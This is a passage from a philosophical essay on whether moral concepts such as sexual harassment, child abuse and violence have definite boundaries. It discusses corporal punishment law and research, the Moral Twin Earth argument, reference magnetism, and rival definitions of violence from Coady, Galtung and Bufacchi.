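Most of this is right, and it counts against the view that a community's existing concepts settle what is wrong. If they did, Wood's complaint would have had no basis until 1975. But although the argument shows that particular acts occurred and were wrong, it does not show that they already belonged to one category with a definite boundary. The names the women rejected would have drawn the boundary differently. "Sexual coercion" would have suggested threats and bargains, and might have left out a man who only brushed against a colleague and leered.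 "Sexual exploitation on the job" would have left out schools and landlords. Each of these concepts could have accurately described real wrongs. The women chose between them partly by asking which would be most useful to people in Wood's position, and the facts about the professor did not settle the choice.

A realist could answer that the wrongs shared a real pattern. Men were using their position at work to treat women as sexually available, and women were losing their jobs, their health and then their benefits as a result. A concept that picks out this pattern explains more than one that groups Wood's professor with every rude colleague. That limits where anyone could reasonably draw the line, but people have continued to draw it in different places within those limits. A university lecturer in Alsace made crude sexual remarks to whole classes, and fifteen of his students testified against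 him. Bonhomme-Janotto and colleagues discuss his case and count the recognition of such "environmental" harassment among that year's developments in French law. Someone can be sure that the lecturer wronged his students and still wonder whether remarks to a whole class are the same kind of wrong as the pursuit of one woman, and what happened to Wood doesn't settle that question.

Her society had no concept of sexual harassment, so it would also be slightly wrong to say that its concept was too narrow. People called what the professor did "flirting", and the benefits office had to treat her reasons for leaving as "personal". The error was that, by any reasonable standard, they used both words too broadly.

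## Child abuse and corporal punishment: two communities that draw the line differently

Like sexual harassment, child abuse existed long before it had a name. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues in Denver described the "battered child syndrome" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their X-rays of small children showed healed fractures that nobody had reported, and they concluded that parents or other carers were often responsible. Almost everyone now agrees that a parent who breaks a baby's arm abuses the baby, but people still disagree about a parent who smacks a five-year-old for running into the road. Scottish law forbids the smack, while English law may allow it. The two communities know each other well and still draw the line in different places, whereas hardly anyone still defends the marital rape exemption.

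### How the concept grew after 1962

The philosopher Ian Hacking noted in *Critical Inquiry* (1991) that people think they mean something quite definite by "child abuse", although the idea had been changing constantly for thirty years. His *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) follows the changes in detail. Kempe's group began with children aged three and under. They later said they had deliberately avoided announcing "physical abuse" in general because they feared conservative colleagues would not put up with it. Nobody thinks a baby can deserve a beating, so the question of a parent's right to punish did not come up. In Gallie's terms, the doctors chose an exemplar that everyone would accept and that lacked the feature people were most likely to dispute. Once the public had accepted it, others could ask whether hitting an older child was the same sort of thing.

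People began to count sexual abuse as child abuse in the 1970s, after feminists such as Florence Rush publicly argued that they should. Victorian courts had punished both sexual offences against children and cruelty to children, but Victorians did not think of the two as one kind of wrong. Researchers also changed their definitions. For a survey in 1967, D. C. Gil counted only non-accidental physical attacks and injuries by carers. In 1975 he told a Senate committee that abuse was anything that hinders the optimal development to which children should be entitled, whatever the cause. This definition would include poverty, and it annoyed the senators, who wanted a problem they could define and act on.

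In 1978 Kempe told an international congress that every society goes through the same stages. A society first denies that abuse happens, then admits that some babies are battered, then recognises other physical abuse and babies who fail to thrive, and later takes up emotional abuse and neglect. In the last stage it tries to make sure that every child is truly wanted. This is a realist history, because it describes each society as gradually discovering more of the abuse that already existed.

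Hacking instead calls child abuse an interactive kind. By this he means that people learn how experts classify them and change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. For example, Kempe's group suggested in 1962 that parents who battered their children had often been battered as children themselves. The idea became popular, and Hacking thinks abusive parents can now be relied on to say they were abused, since this partly excuses them. Their reports then look like evidence for the theory. He also doubts that "child abuse" works like the name of a disease, because there is no single underlying condition for doctors to find.

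Politics also affected what counted as child abuse. In 1984 the US House of Representatives voted 396 to 4 to include the denial of care to newborns with life-threatening handicaps. A doctor from Calcutta had proposed the term "nutritionally battered child" for severely malnourished children, but it never caught on. Campaigners against child abuse mostly ignored child prostitution, perhaps because it happens outside the family.

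Hacking's history makes it harder to believe that one property guided everyone's use of the term "child abuse" from 1962 onwards, but it doesn't refute realism, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says that the idea of child abuse is socially constructed while child abuse is real. He even says that child prostitutes are probably the children most at risk from virtually every form of abuse, which only makes sense if the campaigners' classification left out cases that belonged in it.

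### Where hitting a child is lawful

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child defines corporal punishment as any punishment that uses physical force and is intended to cause some pain or discomfort, "however light". WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) uses this definition and estimates that 1.2 billion children a year receive such punishment at home. According to the BMJ article *Physical punishment of children* (2026), parents may lawfully use it in 129 countries. The British children's charity NSPCC counts more than 60 countries that have banned it.

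About eight years ago, according to NPR's *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools* (2026), a school outside Little Rock, Arkansas, called Tessa Davis to say that her son, who was in kindergarten, had grabbed a girl's jacket and twisted it. The school let her choose between a three-day suspension and having an administrator paddle him. State laws also confirm American parents' right to hit their children at home, according to End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for the USA* (2024). A Czech teacher or parent who paddled a child today would be breaking the law. End Corporal Punishment's *The Czech Republic prohibits all corporal punishment of children* describes a ban that took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers homes, schools, day care, alternative care and penal institutions.

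Scotland and Wales have banned smacking, but in England and Northern Ireland a parent accused of assault can plead "reasonable punishment". According to Black Country Radio's *Smacking leads to worse exam results, research finds* (2026), a judge decides case by case what is reasonable. In England, section 58 of the Children Act 2004 removes the defence if the parent caused actual bodily harm. In June 2026, Northern Irish politicians dropped a proposal to abolish the defence, although the justice minister, Naomi Long, said she would keep campaigning for abolition. In a House of Lords debate that month, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Children*, the government's speaker doubted that changing the law was the most effective way to protect children.

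The English standard is vague. In polling for the NSPCC, 56 per cent of healthcare workers and 51 per cent of teachers said they would not be confident of knowing whether a physical act towards a child was legally reasonable. The standard may also be out of line with what English parents think. RCPCH, the professional body for British paediatricians, cites a poll in which 81 per cent of parents in England called physical punishment unacceptable. But only 59 per cent supported a ban, so at least 22 per cent considered it unacceptable without supporting making it illegal.

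A community's laws are not a reliable guide to its concept of abuse. Scottish and Welsh legislators removed a defence to assault, which did not require them to decide whether every smack is abuse. A legislator might think a light smack is not abuse and still ban it, because a clear rule is easier to follow than a vague one. The public may also disagree with a ban. WHO acknowledges that bans do not always reduce physical punishment quickly, and that many people in countries with bans still consider it necessary.

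### What research on outcomes could settle

Both communities care about what smacking does to children. The best-known attempt to find out is a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, by Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor. They included only studies of spanking, defined as hitting a child on the bottom or limbs with an open hand, because critics had complained that earlier reviews mixed smacks with beatings. They combined 111 results covering 160,927 children and looked at 17 outcomes, including aggression and mental health problems. Children whose parents spanked them did worse on 13 outcomes, and the differences on the other four were not statistically significant.

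The average effect size was d = 0.33, meaning the two groups' average scores were a third of a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average spanked child does worse than about 63 per cent of children who are not spanked. This equals a correlation of about 0.16, so spanking statistically accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between children. Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor also found that the effect sizes for spanking and for physical abuse did not differ substantially.

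The psychologist Robert Larzelere has long argued that such figures do not show that spanking causes the harm. Parents spank difficult children more, so spanked children would behave worse on average even if spanking did nothing. In 2010 Larzelere and two colleagues took the kind of analysis others had used against spanking and applied it to other responses to bad behaviour, such as grounding and psychotherapy. These seemed to make children worse too, presumably not because psychotherapy harmed them but because the analysis had not fully corrected for how troubled they were to begin with.

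Adjusting for each child's earlier behaviour may not solve the problem, because Larzelere and others have shown that two ordinary ways of doing this can give opposite answers. If researchers compare children who started with the same score, spanking tends to look slightly harmful. If they compare the change in each group's scores, it can look slightly helpful, because children who start with unusually bad scores tend to move back towards the average whether or not they are spanked.

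Most later reviewers have not been persuaded that the harm is an illusion. In a 2021 *Lancet* review of 69 studies that followed children over time, Anja Heilmann and colleagues concluded that physical punishment predicts worsening behaviour and is not associated with any improvement. In *Physical punishment and child outcomes in the UK* (2026), Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues linked it to worse results at school. Politis' *Study Links Physical Punishment to Weaker School Outcomes* quotes Ellie Lee, a parenting researcher who campaigns against a ban in England. She found the results plausible but warned against treating smacking as the only explanation for complex outcomes.

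The WHO argues that links between spanking and atypical brain function like that seen in more severe abuse undermine the claim that milder punishment is harmless. This inference seems hasty, since a similar pattern of brain activity need not mean a similar amount of damage, and most critics of smacking don't need it. But the evidence does make it hard to defend smacking as good for children. A parent who smacks his son because he thinks it will make him better behaved in the long run is relying on a factual claim that most of the research contradicts.

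Suppose a naturalist holds that abuse is whatever treatment seriously damages a child. She could then use research to find out whether regular smacking counts as abuse, and whether the damage rises suddenly at some level of severity, which would be an obvious place to draw the line. If the damage rises gradually, as the comparison with physical abuse perhaps suggests, she has to decide how much damage is serious, and she can't settle that by measuring more. She also needs a criterion besides damage. Hacking quotes a writer who pointed out that poverty harms and kills far more children than abuse does, and few people apart from Gil would call being poor a form of abuse. Researchers also usually measure how often parents smack, so she can't infer much from their averages about a single smack in an affectionate home.

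Another argument against smacking does not depend on its average effects. Heilmann and many other campaigners say that children should have the same protection from assault as adults. We condemn a husband who slaps his wife for burning the dinner without needing a study of the long-term effects. Defenders of smacking can reply that parents have an authority over children that husbands do not have over wives. A father may send his daughter to her room for an hour, but he would be committing a crime if he confined an adult guest that way. So the comparison with adults does not settle the matter without a further moral argument about whether a parent's authority includes the use of force.

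### Moral Twin Earth, with "abuse" as the word

If one community cares mainly about damage and the other mainly about the deliberate use of pain, they may not mean the same thing by "abuse." In that case, neither can accuse the other of drawing the line in the wrong place.

A naturalist realist could answer with Richard Boyd's 1988 theory, which extends Putnam's account of "water" to moral words. As Väyrynen explains it in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, a word refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property is then said to causally regulate the use of the word. For "abuse", the mechanisms might include X-rays, adults' testimony about their childhoods, arguments between social workers, and the habit of deferring to doctors.

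On this theory, a whole community can be badly wrong about something and still be talking about it, which is a large advantage for a realist. Boyd thinks Newton's followers, for example, were talking about mass all along, although they were very wrong about space and time. Similarly, Kempe in 1962 could have been talking about the same thing that later writers described as emotional abuse and neglect, even if he had noticed only its most visible form.

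In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that Boyd's theory fails to count some moral disagreements as disagreements. They described a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to guide their actions and to praise and blame each other, just as people on Earth do. But on Earth the property that regulates these words has to do with good consequences, such as producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it has to do with acting on principles that one could will everyone to follow.

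The argument works the same way with "abuse". Suppose that on Earth the word tracks treatment by a carer that does a child serious and lasting damage. On Moral Twin Earth it tracks the deliberate use of pain or fear by a carer to control a child. In both places people are outraged by what they call abuse, report it to the authorities and try to stop it. Here is how four cases come out:

| Case | Serious, lasting damage | Deliberate pain or fear |
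|---|---|---|
| A father burns his son with a cigarette to stop him crying, and the boy is never the same again | Abuse | Abuse |
| A mother gives a light smack that has no lasting effect | Not abuse | Abuse |
| An anxious couple keep a healthy girl indoors for years without threats, and she never learns to make friends | Abuse | Not abuse |
| A tired father forgets to collect his daughter from a party | Not abuse | Not abuse |

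The argument then runs as follows:

1. Damage regulates the use of "abuse" on Earth, and deliberate pain or fear regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
2. If Boyd's theory is right, "abuse" therefore refers to damage on Earth and to deliberate pain or fear on Moral Twin Earth.
3. These properties have different extensions, since a light smack has one and lacks the other.
4. So when an Earth mother says "a light smack is not abuse" and a Twin mother says "a light smack is abuse", both speak truly and neither contradicts the other.
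5. But they clearly seem to contradict each other.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong about what "abuse" refers to.

The word "water" doesn't raise this problem, because once people from Putnam's two planets find out that they have been using it for different liquids, they have nothing left to argue about. The two mothers, however, could learn everything about what regulates each other's use of "abuse" and still want to argue.

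If step 2 is right, the Twin mother also can't say that Earth's concept of abuse is too narrow. That would be like telling a German that his use of "Gift" is too narrow because he applies it only to poison. People on Earth might still make mistakes about damage and so apply their word too narrowly by that standard. But if she complained that the word should cover the smack itself, she would be confusing two words that sound alike.

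Väyrynen mentions that one could resist step 5 by denying that people must refer to the same thing to disagree. The two mothers might be disagreeing about what "abuse" should stand for (a metalinguistic negotiation) or about whether to smack. On this account they still disagree, but the Earth mother's sentence is still true, and a realist who thinks smacking is abuse wants to say it is false.

England and Scotland also differ from Earth and Moral Twin Earth because English and Scottish social workers speak the same language, read the same journals and learned the word "abuse" from largely the same people. According to Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Horgan and Timmons grant, for the sake of argument, that one family of properties regulates the moral judgments of human beings in general. So a realist can accept their thought experiment and still hold that the English and the Scots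 are talking about the same thing. But the possibility of disagreement would then depend on historical contact. It is hard to see why the Scots could not still disagree with the English about smacking if they had developed their views on an undiscovered island.

### Whether better reasoning would bring the two communities together

Väyrynen thinks Boyd's theory can deal with the objection as it stands. The theory requires that a community's reasoning tend to bring the community closer to the truth about whatever its word refers to. He asks what would happen if both communities went on reasoning, free from bias and bad luck.

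The two communities might converge. Earth parents might listen to adults who were smacked as children and decide that humiliation matters even when it leaves no lasting damage. Twin parents might meet the girl who never learned to make friends. If both then came to agree, the best explanation would be that one property had been regulating both words all along and that the communities had held different theories of it. Boyd explains past disagreements about slavery this way, and he thinks distorting influences such as self-interest prolonged them. Similar influences could distort views about smacking, since people do not like to believe that they wronged their children or that their own parents wronged them.

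Or perhaps the two communities would never agree. Väyrynen argues that we should expect them to converge if "abuse" played the same practical role in both, both began with beliefs near enough to the truth, and both used equally reliable methods. So if they never agree, at least one of these similarities is missing. Whichever it is, we can no longer be confident that the two communities refer to the same property, and Horgan and Timmons need it to be clear that they do.

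This is a good reply for "good". It assumes that at most one of the communities is approaching the truth about goodness, which any moral realist will accept. That assumption is much less safe for "abuse". People on Earth might be getting steadily better at recognising damage, while people on Moral Twin Earth get better at recognising the deliberate use of pain and fear. Both are real and matter to children. The two communities could therefore never agree on a boundary, even if neither had made a mistake.

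Väyrynen allows for something like this in a footnote. If two communities developed towards ways of flourishing that cannot be ranked against each other, "good" might partially denote each of two versions of the good, an idea he takes from Boyd. If "abuse" worked the same way, the father with the cigarette would definitely be committing abuse, the forgetful father definitely would not, and the smack would be abuse on one partial denotation but not on the other. Although the theory is realist, the result is almost the same as if there were several reasonable standards.

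Väyrynen also points out that people who give the same verdict on a case can still disagree about it. Everyone thinks that the father with the cigarette abuses his son. The Twin mother thinks it would still have been abuse if the boy had recovered completely, and the Earth mother denies this. Väyrynen says such differences are most naturally seen as rival theories of one property. Reitan saw the same pattern in disputes about rape, where people accept an exemplar but disagree about which of its features matter, and took it as a sign of essential contestedness. So we can't tell from the pattern alone which of them is right.

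Merli also considers the end of moral inquiry, but doubts that it would turn out as Horgan and Timmons need. Their argument requires two communities with different moral theories, each fully coherent and stable under criticism. There may not be many such theories. Merli suggests that views which mix concern for consequences with strict rules tend to prove unstable when people examine them. Someone who starts from ordinary opinions may find this when reading Peter Singer on the duty to give to the poor. If most starting points lead to the same moral theory, early differences do not show that people were talking about different things.

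This too seems better suited to "right" than to "abuse". A complete theory of right action must cover every case where good consequences and strict rules conflict, so its inconsistencies keep causing trouble. People who use the word "abuse" only have to distinguish some ways of treating children from others. They can define abuse as treatment that does serious damage or deliberately uses pain. That definition is coherent, and so is one that includes only one of those criteria. There may be many stable ways to define abuse.

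Merli has a second argument for the case in which the communities do not converge. If our wiser descendants had considered the Twin theory carefully and rejected it, they would probably say that the Twins mean something else by "right". Since they would have thought about it more than we have, we should trust them and give up our impression that the two planets disagree. Merli thinks we have this impression partly because each theory captures some of our present, unrefined thinking.

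It is odd to call a disagreement unreal because people would no longer have it once they had finished thinking. A couple arguing about whether to smack their son have not finished thinking, and the word "abuse" in their argument may not yet have the meaning that either theory would give it. Merli considers a similar possibility for theories that end up only slightly different, and says that our present word might turn out to be ambiguous between two senses. If that happened with "abuse", neither parent would have been using the word too narrowly, because people had not yet separated its two senses.

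### Reference magnetism

If the way people reason can't guarantee that they refer to the same thing, perhaps the world can. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that the way we use a word always fits more than one property. Everything anyone has ever called "green" is also "green if someone first sees it before the year 2100, and otherwise blue". Yet we obviously mean green. Lewis explained this by arguing that some properties are more natural, or "elite", than others because they mark real similarities between things. On his view, a word refers to the property that best combines being elite with fitting how people use the word. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because elite properties seem to attract nearby words.

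Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied the idea to Horgan and Timmons's problem in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). If one moral property is much more elite than the others nearby, the moral words used on Earth and Moral Twin Earth may both refer to it, even though people on the two planets use them somewhat differently. The two groups would then be disagreeing about the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong.

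A realist who adopts this solution must explain what makes a moral property elite. Lewis's clearest examples came from fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and a definition of "wrong" in terms of particles would be extremely long. So she has to say that moral properties are elite for some other reason, perhaps that they explain a lot or that ethics could not do without them. Many philosophers will find that harder to believe than the claim about reference it is supposed to support.

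The attraction must also have the right strength. If it is too weak, the differences in use between the planets will outweigh it and the original problem returns. But if it is too strong, people may end up referring to something they don't care about. Suppose lasting damage to a child is an elite property because developmental psychologists can explain so much with it, and that it attracts the Twins' word "abuse". It is hard to accept that the Twins, who have always condemned harmless smacks, would all have been wrong simply because psychologists find another property more useful.

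A further problem with "abuse" is that there may be no elite property near enough. Wronging a child might be an elite property, but it covers too much, since a mother who breaks a promise to take her son swimming may wrong him without abusing him. The realist needs an elite property that picks out only the wrongs to children that are abuse, and the history of the concept gives her little reason to expect one. Since 1962 people have used the word for broken bones, sexual touching, neglect and the denial of care to newborns. Hacking quotes a remark that "nothing is 'naturally' child abuse". This may go too far if it means that torturing a baby is abuse only by convention, but it is probably right about the concept's outer boundary.

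### From "right" to "abuse"

Horgan and Timmons's argument relies on "right" having the same function on both planets, which is to guide what people do. The function of "abuse" depends much more on institutions. In 1962 Kempe and his colleagues told doctors not to accept a child's return home if there was even a moderate risk that the injuries would happen again. For them, a diagnosis of battering was itself a reason to take the child away.

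Something like this happened in the north-east of England in 1987, when two paediatricians diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within a few months, relying heavily on one physical sign. The authorities immediately removed many of the children from their homes and explained little to them or their parents. Of the 121 children, 98 were back home by July 1988. According to Hacking, the official inquiry supported almost all the diagnoses, and he thinks most of the children probably were being abused. The disaster came from the authorities treating removal as the automatic next step after a diagnosis.

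There are good reasons to use the word "abuse" sparingly if applying it leads a social worker to take the child away, but a broader use does less harm if it leads to an offer of help for the parents. *Physical punishment of children* describes parents who took parenting classes as an alternative to prosecution, some of whom said they had become more confident. So a social worker in a country that removes children may refuse to call a smack abuse, while a colleague in a country that offers classes calls it abuse, and the two may agree completely about how bad the smack is. In Väyrynen's terms, the word has a different practical role in each country, so we should be less sure that the social workers disagree.

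A realist could use this by dividing the question. She could apply her theory of reference to "wrong", the word philosophers designed it for, and hold that there is a fact about whether smacking wrongs a child and how seriously. She could then say that a community uses "abuse" for wrongs by carers that are serious enough to justify its response to abuse. Two communities with different child-protection services could then draw different lines without either being mistaken. But a community would be mistaken if it drew its line where it did because it failed to see that smacking wrongs children, or underestimated how seriously.

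This seems to be the most that the realist replies can establish for a word like "abuse", but it still allows that the English and the Scots could be wrong about something. If researchers proved that even occasional smacks do lasting damage, English parents who care about damage would have to move their line, by their own standard. If researchers proved that light smacks do none, the Scots would lose one of their reasons for the ban. They could still say that a child, like an adult, has a right not to be hit, and whether that is true does not depend on how much damage smacking does.

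## Violence: one disputed concept or several different ones

People who disagree about violence can be less sure that they are discussing the same subject than English and Scottish social workers who disagree about a smack. Some apply the word only to acts such as stabbings and bombings, while others also apply it to a famine, a tax system or a lecture. Gallie thought that rivals who begin from the same clear example can share one concept and dispute it indefinitely. But "violence" may have come to stand for several different things, in which case they have no single concept to dispute.

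### Three definitions

In *Violence*, the philosopher Coady (1998) starts with cases that anyone can recognise without a theory, such as knife attacks, savage beatings, shootings and torture. He builds on the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of violence as the exercise of physical force to injure people or damage property. Coady thinks this definition is arguably too narrow, because a parent can humiliate a vulnerable child so cruelly that the child collapses. He therefore also counts psychological force if its effects are as immediate and overwhelming as in that case.

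Coady defines violence as requiring intentional injury, but not wrongdoing. In Melbourne in 1994, a man killed two strangers and kept firing at police and motorists until a police marksman shot him dead. Under Coady's definition, the marksman used violence, though he was justified in doing so. Coady rejects definitions of violence as the illegitimate use of force, partly because they imply that two legitimate states at war with each other are not engaged in violence.

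The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, wanted a much wider concept. He assumed that peace is the absence of violence. If violence were only intentional bodily harm, a terribly unjust society could count as peaceful, and "too little is rejected when peace is held up as an ideal". He therefore compared people's actual physical and mental development with the level they could reach using the knowledge and resources available. He defined violence as whatever widens the gap between the two or keeps it from shrinking.

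Galtung argues that a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was hardly violence, because it may well have been unavoidable, so that people's potential health was no better than their actual health. He counts a death from the same disease in 1969, "despite all the medical resources in the world", as violence, even if nobody attacked the patient. He calls violence personal if someone commits it, as when one husband beats his wife, and structural if it is built into the way a society works, as when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance.

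One odd consequence is that violence can increase just because P, the potential level of human realization, rises. If chemists found a cure for an untreatable disease, deaths from it would start to count as violence until the cure reached everyone, even though nobody had begun to treat the patients worse. People's mental potential is also hard to determine. Galtung suggested relying on values that nearly everyone accepts, so that avoidable illiteracy is violence but a shortage of Christians is not. He admitted that this was unsatisfactory.

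The political philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi looked for a definition between these two. In a review of his 2007 book *Violence and social justice*, Tronto (2010) quotes his definition of violence as a "violation of integrity", with integrity meaning wholeness or intactness. The violator may act or fail to act, and may intend the result or only foresee it. A nurse who withholds a patient's insulin to kill him therefore does violence to him, but on Coady's definition she probably does not, because she uses no force.

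In *Three questions about violence*, Bufacchi (2022) asks whether there can be violence against something already broken. There surely can, because if torturers have broken a prisoner and beat him again the next day, the second beating is violence too. So violence can't always consist in destroying something intact.

Here is how the definitions apply to three events:

| Event | Coady | Bufacchi | Galtung |
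|---|---|---|---|
| A man breaks a stranger's jaw in a car park | Violence | Violence | Violence |
| Villagers die of tuberculosis because they cannot afford the drugs | Not violence | Violence if somebody foreseeably failed to prevent it | Violence |
| At a family party, a father makes a speech mocking his son's stammer until the boy breaks down | Violence | Violence | Violence |

The villagers' case is most awkward for Bufacchi. He rejects the idea of structural violence and thinks we should call exploitation "exploitation". But when ministers read the mortality figures every year and still don't pay for the drugs, their inaction seems to meet his own definition of violence. He can exclude the deaths only if responsibility is spread so widely that no particular person failed the villagers, and such cases may be rare.

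The agreement about the speech depends on its effect on the boy. If he has heard it all before and goes on eating, Coady would no longer call the speech violence, since it overwhelms nobody, and Bufacchi would have trouble showing that the father had violated the boy's integrity. Galtung might still count it, because he held that a lie is violence even if nobody believes it. On this view, the father commits violence if he falsely says that nobody at school likes his son. Polite lies apparently count too, such as a guest falsely saying that she enjoyed the soup, though Galtung adds that a lie may sometimes be the least evil option.

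### Whether words can be violence

Public argument has focused much more on speech than on tuberculosis. In October 2025, a few weeks after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated at Utah Valley University, the free-speech organisation FIRE and the polling company College Pulse surveyed 2,028 American undergraduates. FIRE's *After the Earthquake* (2025) reports that the sample deliberately included extra students from Utah Valley, 204 in all, and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

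In one survey question, students rated how well the statement "words can be violence" described their thoughts. According to the magazine Reason (2025), 22 per cent answered "completely" and 25 per cent "mostly". Other reports said that nine out of ten students agreed. Graham Hillard pointed out in *Violence and ‘violence’* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that this figure includes the 28 per cent who said "somewhat" and the 15 per cent who said "slightly".

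Hillard still thinks that, after a murder, no students should have confused speech with violence. But the statement is only that words *can* be violence, and a student can agree with that without confusing the two. Paulson (2025) observes in *College students on words and violence* that threatening to murder someone is clearly a violent act even if there is no weapon. A student who counts death threats as violence, but no other speech, ought to answer "completely". So should Coady, who thinks that "verbal violence" is sometimes only a metaphor but can be literally true of a tongue-lashing. All three philosophers would accept the statement.

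Pollsters could find out who has a wide concept of violence only by asking about cases, such as a death threat, the father's speech, a slur shouted across a street and a lecture against immigration. FIRE's figures on another slogan, "silence is violence", are a little more informative, because someone who stays silent uses no force. Hillard reports that 79 per cent of students agreed with it to some degree, but only 29 per cent agreed "mostly" or "completely".

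Coady associates the wide sense of "violence" with the political left, but others use it too. One of the provocative statements FIRE put to students was that a "trans-identified male" in a female-only space "is committing a violent abusive act". Merely being in a room is not violence on Coady's definition, whether or not it is wrong for other reasons.

Which concept people have matters because most of us think force is sometimes justified in defence against violence. Outside Utah Valley, 32 per cent of the students thought it could be acceptable, at least in rare cases, to use violence to stop a campus speech. Someone who believes a lecture is violence in the same sense as a punch has an argument for that view, which is not available to someone who means only that words can do serious damage.

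### De Haan's argument that violence is essentially contested

In *Violence as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2008), the criminologist Willem de Haan argues that nobody will ever settle how to define violence, because there will always be good arguments for both narrow and wide definitions. He shows that researchers struggle to keep to narrow ones. For example, a panel of the US National Research Council defined violence as behaviour that intentionally threatens, attempts or inflicts physical harm, but then relaxed the definition to discuss psychological injuries in families.

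Wide definitions have the opposite problem of covering too much. The criminologist Stuart Henry defines violence as the use of power to cause another person any form of harm, including harm to their finances, social status or moral standards. P. A. J. Waddington and two colleagues, who studied violence at work, feared that an inclusive definition would cover almost any situation that somebody finds disagreeable. They also saw a risk of circular reasoning, in which a researcher concludes that a man acted violently because other people felt frightened of him.

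De Haan concludes that researchers should choose a definition that suits their problem. A historian studying whether violence has declined over several centuries relies mostly on court records, so a narrow, legal definition works better. A criminologist who wants to understand what victims experience needs a wider definition, because a narrow one would exclude some of their experiences before she had heard about them.

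This advice is sensible but an awkward argument for essential contestedness. If the historian and the criminologist need different definitions because they do different jobs, they have nothing to contest, whereas the rival supporters in Gallie's example all want the same title for their own team. De Haan partly concedes this when he writes that, strictly speaking, Gallie's notion may not be appropriate here and it may be better to call definitions of violence "radically or fundamentally contested".

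He has better evidence in a study by the sociologist Malin Åkerström, who interviewed nursing home staff. Elderly residents sometimes slapped, pinched or hit them. The staff described these events freely but insisted that they were "not violence". Åkerström thinks that talking this way allowed them to treat the residents as people who needed care and whose behaviour was normal, and to keep their own role as carers. Police officers, by contrast, have an interest in describing similar acts as violence, because it makes their work look dangerous and important. Here people do seem to disagree about how to regard the same slap, and a nurse and a police officer dealing with the same resident could not settle the disagreement by each choosing a definition.

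### Whether a shared exemplar is enough

Philosophers often explain essential contestedness by distinguishing a concept from rival conceptions of it. John Rawls applied this distinction to justice in 1971. He held that people with very different views can share the concept of justice because they agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between their competing claims. Their conceptions of justice differ over which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

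Gallie's exemplar is likewise meant to ensure that all the rival uses are uses of one concept. Coady, Bufacchi and Galtung would all accept the man in the car park as an exemplar of violence, but agreeing on an exemplar isn't enough to make their concepts the same. A botanist and a cook both accept an apple as a perfect example of a fruit. The botanist also counts cucumbers, because they develop from the flower and contain seeds, while the cook puts them with the vegetables. They have two different concepts despite sharing a word and an exemplar, and neither thinks the other has made a mistake.

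The cook and the botanist have nothing to disagree about because "fruit" is not a term of praise or blame, but "violence" carries a negative judgment. Finlay (2017), in *The Concept of Violence in International Theory*, compares it with "courage", which nobody can use sincerely to disparage, and "murder", which nobody can use for a justified act. "Violence" falls between them, because we presume that a violent act is wrong unless someone shows a sufficient reason for it. Finlay says that Galtung keeps this negative attitude but changes the criteria for what deserves it. If so, Galtung and Coady disagree about what deserves this attitude, which requires them to share a concept, or at least the attitude.

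However, Coady and Galtung may not even share the same attitude when they condemn violence. Coady has in mind our particular fear of people who set out to hurt us. He also thinks that even justified violence is regrettable, since those who use it may misjudge or escalate. When Galtung condemns structural violence, he means that a society which contains it is not at peace. The difference shows in what each thinks people may do in response. According to Finlay, the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, used the idea of structural violence to justify attacking bankers. Galtung resisted that conclusion. He was surely right to, but then calling poverty "violence" doesn't permit the kind of response we normally allow against an attacker.

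One can also test for ambiguity by giving each side its own word. If "attack" stands for what Coady calls violence and "avoidable deprivation" for Galtung's gap between the potential and the actual, Galtung can agree that nobody attacked the villagers with tuberculosis, and Coady can agree that they suffered avoidable deprivation. Galtung even offered "social injustice" as another name for structural violence, to avoid overworking the word "violence".

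Galtung and Coady would still disagree about whether a country without attacks but full of avoidable deprivation is at peace. *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (2017) suggests that a concept is essentially contestable if it refers to an ideal or if people can fully understand it only in the light of an ideal. Peace is an ideal, and Galtung defines violence by its relation to peace. Coady does not, so they may be contesting the concept of peace rather than violence.

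The philosopher John Harris's argument for a wide concept of violence fits Gallie's account better. As Finlay explains it, Harris begins with slow poisoning, which seems to belong with stabbing even though it is neither sudden nor forceful, so violence doesn't have to be either. If what matters is that one person is responsible for serious harm to another, Harris argues, then someone who lets another person starve when he could help also commits violence.

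Anyone who counts poisoning as violence, but not letting others starve, has to say what the poisoner shares with the stabber but not with the man who lets others starve. Finlay answers that an attacker means to do harm and also chooses a method that defeats the victim's means of escape or defence. A poisoner does this by hiding the poison in food, whereas the man who merely fails to help does not. Harris and Finlay are both trying to explain what is central to an exemplar they both accept, and each can see why the other's cases are persuasive, so they seem to share a contested concept of violence in Gallie's sense. Galtung's concept overlaps with theirs but is probably a different one, since he derived it from an ideal of peace.

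### The objections that Gallie's thesis is incoherent or relativist

Even the dispute between Harris and Finlay would not count as essentially contested if nothing could. Critics of Gallie have argued that the thesis is incoherent, roughly as follows:

1. Two people can disagree about what violence is only if they share a concept of violence.
2. If they share the concept, they share a standard for applying it.
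3. If they share a standard, they can use it to settle their disagreement.
4. So either they can settle the disagreement or they do not really have one.

A defender of Gallie should deny step 3, because a shared standard can be incomplete. Two teachers may agree to mark essays for accuracy and originality but disagree about whether a careful, dull essay is better than a brilliant one with mistakes. They disagree about the same thing, and they could easily settle many other comparisons. In the same way, Harris and Finlay can agree that intention, harm and responsibility all matter to violence without agreeing on how much each matters.

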